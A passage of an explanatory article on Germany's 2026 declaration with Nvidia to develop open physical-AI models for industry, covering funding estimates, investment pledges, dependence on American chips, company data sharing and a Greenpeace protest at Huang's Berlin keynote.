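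No full text of the declaration has turned up, so this account relies on the announcements and reports about them. EconoTimes' *Germany Seeks to Bring Smaller Firms Into NVIDIA Physical AI Plan* (2026) gives the most detail. Reiche's economics ministry and the research ministry, which Dorothee Bär took over in May 2025, signed for Germany. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger, whose ministry is responsible for the data centre strategy, did not sign, which fits the declaration's focus on developing AI models rather than building data centres.

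The partners want to develop models for physical AI, particularly specialised, open models for industry. The government named two families of Nvidia models as possible starting points. Nemotron models work mainly with language, while Cosmos models generate and predict images of the physical world. Developers could train one of these further on German data, such as fault reports and operating manuals for packaging machines. Manufacturers could then adapt the result to their own machines, as Huang recommends.

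The government hopes for higher productivity, greater competitiveness and technological sovereignty. It also wants to "systematically bring industrial AI into widespread use", according to Telecompaper's *Germany cooperates with Nvidia to advance physical AI*. Smaller companies should benefit, and Plattform Industrie 4.0 is supposed to involve them.

The platform's members have worked for years on the "administration shell", a standard way to describe a machine digitally so that software from different makers can read the same data. A common format would help developers train one model on records from many factories. But the platform is a forum with working groups and has no large budget for supporting companies. A metalworking firm with 80 employees may not have anyone to send to its meetings.

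The first companies associated with the project are not typical of the Mittelstand either. The government expected around a dozen German participants, including Siemens and the carmaker Audi, which are both very large, and Black Forest Labs, a well-funded start-up. Smaller firms that play no part in development may still benefit later if the finished models are free to use.

### Money and obligations

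Neither the government nor Nvidia announced a sum or a timetable. Under the earlier proposal that Handelsblatt reported, the state would have invested hundreds of millions of euros and paid for computing capacity and model training in Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud. The government may have dropped that plan or left the money for a later budget decision. Writing for the technology site Notebookcheck the day after the signing, Hintze still expected a sum in the hundreds of millions (*Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung*).

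Hintze also expected some of the work to continue SOOFI, a German project to build open language models that involves the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, other research institutes and the Berlin company Merantix Momentum. The federal government gave the project €20 million in funding, which officially ran out in the summer of 2026. In August the researchers presented SOOFI S, a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They had trained it on about 27 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

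A rough calculation gives an idea of what hundreds of millions could buy. Training a model takes about six calculations per parameter for each token:

6 × 30 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁴ calculations

If a modern GPU performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) useful calculations per second, the final training run of SOOFI S took about 1.35 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of €3 per GPU-hour, it would have cost around €4 million, or less if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do. At the same rent, €200 million would pay for nearly 50 times as much computing, enough to rent all 10,000 GPUs planned for the first stage of the Industrial AI Cloud for about nine months.

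Some of the money would have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, so the real multiple would be lower. The reported sum would still be enough for a much larger German model than SOOFI S, but not enough to match OpenAI. Specialised industrial models are therefore a sensible choice, since German companies have the data for them.

The declaration does not seem to oblige anyone to do much. Partners usually sign a declaration of intent before they negotiate contracts, and neither side can normally sue if the other withdraws. Hintze writes that Nvidia would contribute Blackwell chips, software, engineers and expertise, but that it is still unclear which services the partners are bound to provide. He also asks who would receive the public money and who would own the finished models.

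If the ministries pay Telekom for computing, and Telekom buys more GPUs to supply it, part of a German research budget becomes revenue for Nvidia, which matters when judging Nvidia's motives. The state might well get good value, because Nvidia's engineers know how to train large models. But it should compare Nvidia's contribution with what it pays, and the public announcements do not give enough information to do that.

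### The €4.1 trillion estimate

Business leaders responded to Huang's warning with an estimate that covered more than AI. Made for Germany, the investment initiative that Siemens and Deutsche Bank set up, estimated that Germany had potential for €2.9 trillion to €4.1 trillion by 2035. Most reports used only the upper figure. According to EconoTimes, the estimate covers both investment and financing, and it includes industry, energy, infrastructure and defence as well as AI. The reported figures do not give AI's share.

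"Potential" means money investors could put in if conditions were right. The members named high costs and regulation as obstacles. Over ten years, the estimate averages between €290 billion and €410 billion a year. Public and private investors in Germany currently put roughly €900 billion a year into buildings, machines and similar assets. If the initiative means additional money, Germany would need to raise its investment by a third or more. If it includes projects companies would carry out anyway, the estimate is much less remarkable.

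The initiative's figures for its own members are firmer, but they imply only modest growth in annual investment. Its 147 members plan to invest more than €850 billion from 2025 to 2028, including more than €200 billion already invested in 2025. That leaves about €650 billion for the remaining three years, or about €217 billion a year, which is about 8% more than in 2025. Made for Germany started in July 2025 with 61 companies and plans for €631 billion, so much of the increase in the total since then probably comes from new members.

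On the second day of the summit, Merz said that companies wanted to invest €800 billion, according to n-tv's *Merz* (2026). He also announced that companies had agreed to invest about €230 billion. The €800 billion is close to the initiative's total and may well refer to much of the same money. Adding the three figures could count the same investment, such as a factory planned by a member company, up to three times.

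None of this contradicts Huang. The companies told investors that Germany has room to grow, which implies that it has invested too little. They disagreed with him mainly about the cause, blaming costs and rules where he had blamed mindset. Companies that want lower taxes and fewer rules have an interest in that explanation, just as Nvidia has an interest in urging them to move faster.

### Dependence on an American supplier

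Germany's plans for digital sovereignty already relied on Nvidia's chips, and the declaration would add Nvidia's models. ComputerBase noted in its summary of the agreement that the government was relying on a partner from the United States. This reliance could undermine Germany's digital sovereignty, depending on which parts of the system Germany would control.

Deutsche Telekom (2025) set out its answer when it presented the first customers of the Industrial AI Cloud in November 2025. Telekom provides the building and the computers, while the German software company SAP provides the platform and applications for public institutions. The two companies promised high standards of data protection and security and wanted to develop such services on a common "Deutschland-Stack", a shared set of German technology. If the ministries use the same cloud for their new models, they would depend on these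 suppliers:

| Part | Supplier | If the supplier withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | The installed chips would keep working, but expansion and repairs would become difficult |
| Programming tools for the chips | Nvidia | Existing versions would keep working without updates |
| Base models | Nvidia, possibly with SOOFI | Developers would keep the published versions but get no new ones from Nvidia |
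| Building and operation | Deutsche Telekom | A German operator would have to take over |
| Platform for public institutions | SAP | Public bodies would have to move to other software |

The last column is an estimate.

The arrangement protects data fairly well. American law can force an American cloud provider to hand over data it stores abroad. Nvidia only supplies the chips in Munich and does not need access to the data Telekom's customers process on them. So a German carmaker that puts its designs there takes less legal risk than one that rents GPUs from Amazon or Microsoft.

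It does little to protect the supply of chips. The US government is a greater threat to that supply than Nvidia, which wants to sell. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. Germany was exempt, but Poland and several other EU members were not. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Switching to AMD would not help, because AMD is also an American company.

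An export ban would take time to hurt Germany, since a data centre can use its chips for around five years. But a country that wants to expand its compute quickly needs regular deliveries of new chips. Germany could avoid the risk only by waiting for a competitive European chip, and it would fall further behind in the meantime. The objection is therefore a good reason to qualify the claim that the partnership is sovereign, but a weaker reason to refuse the chips.

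Open models somewhat reduce the dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and engineers can adapt it to other makers' chips with some effort. But Nvidia can stop publishing new versions or design them to run best on its own hardware.

### Control over company data

Merz's appeal to open the doors leaves undecided how companies should make their data available. A company could let an AI model use its data while keeping that data on its own premises, pool the data with other manufacturers, or give it to the developers of a shared model. A manager might agree to the first option, refuse the other two, and still be following the chancellor's advice.

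A Mittelstand company that makes bottling machines for breweries might collect data on speeds, stoppages and worn parts. A model trained on records from many makers could predict faults better than one trained only on the company's own records. But a competitor could learn from the same records which designs last longest, or how much beer a customer produces. Removing names and exact quantities first lowers the risk but makes the data less useful. Federated learning also lowers the risk, because each company trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to the model. However, researchers have shown that these changes can sometimes reveal parts of the original data.

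The bottling company may not be free to share the data from its machines. Under the EU's Data Act, a manufacturer needs a contract with the user of a connected machine before it can use the machine's non-personal data, so the company would need the breweries' agreement. Much of the data that Merz called available to German companies therefore requires their customers' consent.

Huang responded to the fear of losing control by warning against giving knowledge and value away abroad, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Wirtschaftspolitik* (2026), a dpa report from the summit. He could mean this sincerely, since Nvidia earns money from chips regardless of who owns the data.

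His warning fits badly with open models, however. If German manufacturers put their knowledge into a model that anyone can download, a machine maker in China can download it too. The developers could avoid this by publishing only a general model and letting each company train a private version on its most valuable records. But the shared model would then contain less of the knowledge that sets German manufacturers apart, and the Mittelstand would gain less from it. The ministries will have to decide how much of that knowledge goes into the public version, and that decision includes Hintze's question about ownership.

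### The protest at GTC Berlin

The protesters at Huang's keynote on 21 October objected to how Nvidia does business, and did not dispute that Germany was behind. *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they stood on chairs and held up a banner with the Greenpeace logo about 20 minutes into the speech, while Huang was showing the Vera Rubin hardware. Greenpeace said its activists also projected the slogan "NVIDIA, clean up your dirty business" onto the stage.

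One protester called out that Nvidia chips had been found in Russian drones and asked what Huang was doing about it. She was apparently referring to an August statement by Ukraine's military intelligence service, which reported finding a Jetson Orin module in a Russian S-71 cruise missile, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Business Insider article. Jetson Orin is a small computer that can help robots and other machines recognise objects, including a missile's targets. It belongs to the same physical AI business that Huang was promoting in Berlin.

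The Ukrainians did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly supplying the part. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but its distributors sell such modules in many countries and buyers can resell them, which makes it harder to keep them out of Russia.

Huang asked the security staff to give the protester a chance to speak. As they led the group out, he said, "All important issues, but let me get through my keynote." He did not answer the question, and Nvidia had not replied to Business Insider's request for comment when the article appeared. Stanciuc noted that Nvidia's live blog of the speech left out the protest.

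In its press release, Greenpeace put the environment first and did not mention Russia. Benjamin Stephan, a campaigner at Greenpeace International, said that data centres were damaging water supplies and soil and raising electricity bills, while communities in East Asia bore the burden of chip manufacturing. Greenpeace also accused Nvidia of inflating a financial bubble. It made three main demands:

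- Nvidia should invest substantially in additional renewable energy.
- It should extend its target of 100% renewable energy from its own operations to its whole manufacturing supply chain by 2030.
- It should have independent auditors check its distributors, subsidiaries and other sellers, so that its products do not end up in military equipment or serve to violate human rights.

An audit would probably catch some careless distributors, but it would work less well against a smuggler who buys a few modules at a time through front companies, because an auditor cannot follow every small computer after its first sale. Greenpeace's demand to keep the chips out of all military equipment would prevent Germany's own armed forces and Ukraine, as well as Russia, from using them.

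The demand about the supply chain matters for German data centres too. Buying renewable electricity in Germany does not reduce the emissions from making their chips, which arise mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, where power companies still burn a lot of fossil fuel. If clean power were plentiful, Germany could build quickly, as Huang wants, and still impose the conditions Greenpeace wants. Because grid connections are scarce, the government has to choose between the two more often, and its plan to loosen the efficiency rules for data centres favours speed.

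### After the summit

The most concrete step since October was the expansion of the Munich site, which Telekom announced on 9 November. Telekom had sold out its existing capacity, so it would have needed more chips even without the declaration. But if the ministries want to train their models there, as Handelsblatt reported before the summit, they will have to compete with paying customers for some of the new capacity.

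Huang left his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November but returned after eleven days. His absence probably did not affect the plans much, because it was brief and the ministries had signed with the company. The government had said its next step was to bring researchers, industry and smaller companies together through Plattform Industrie 4.0. It would commit itself to considerably more if it set a budget, signed a contract for computing time or decided who owns the models.
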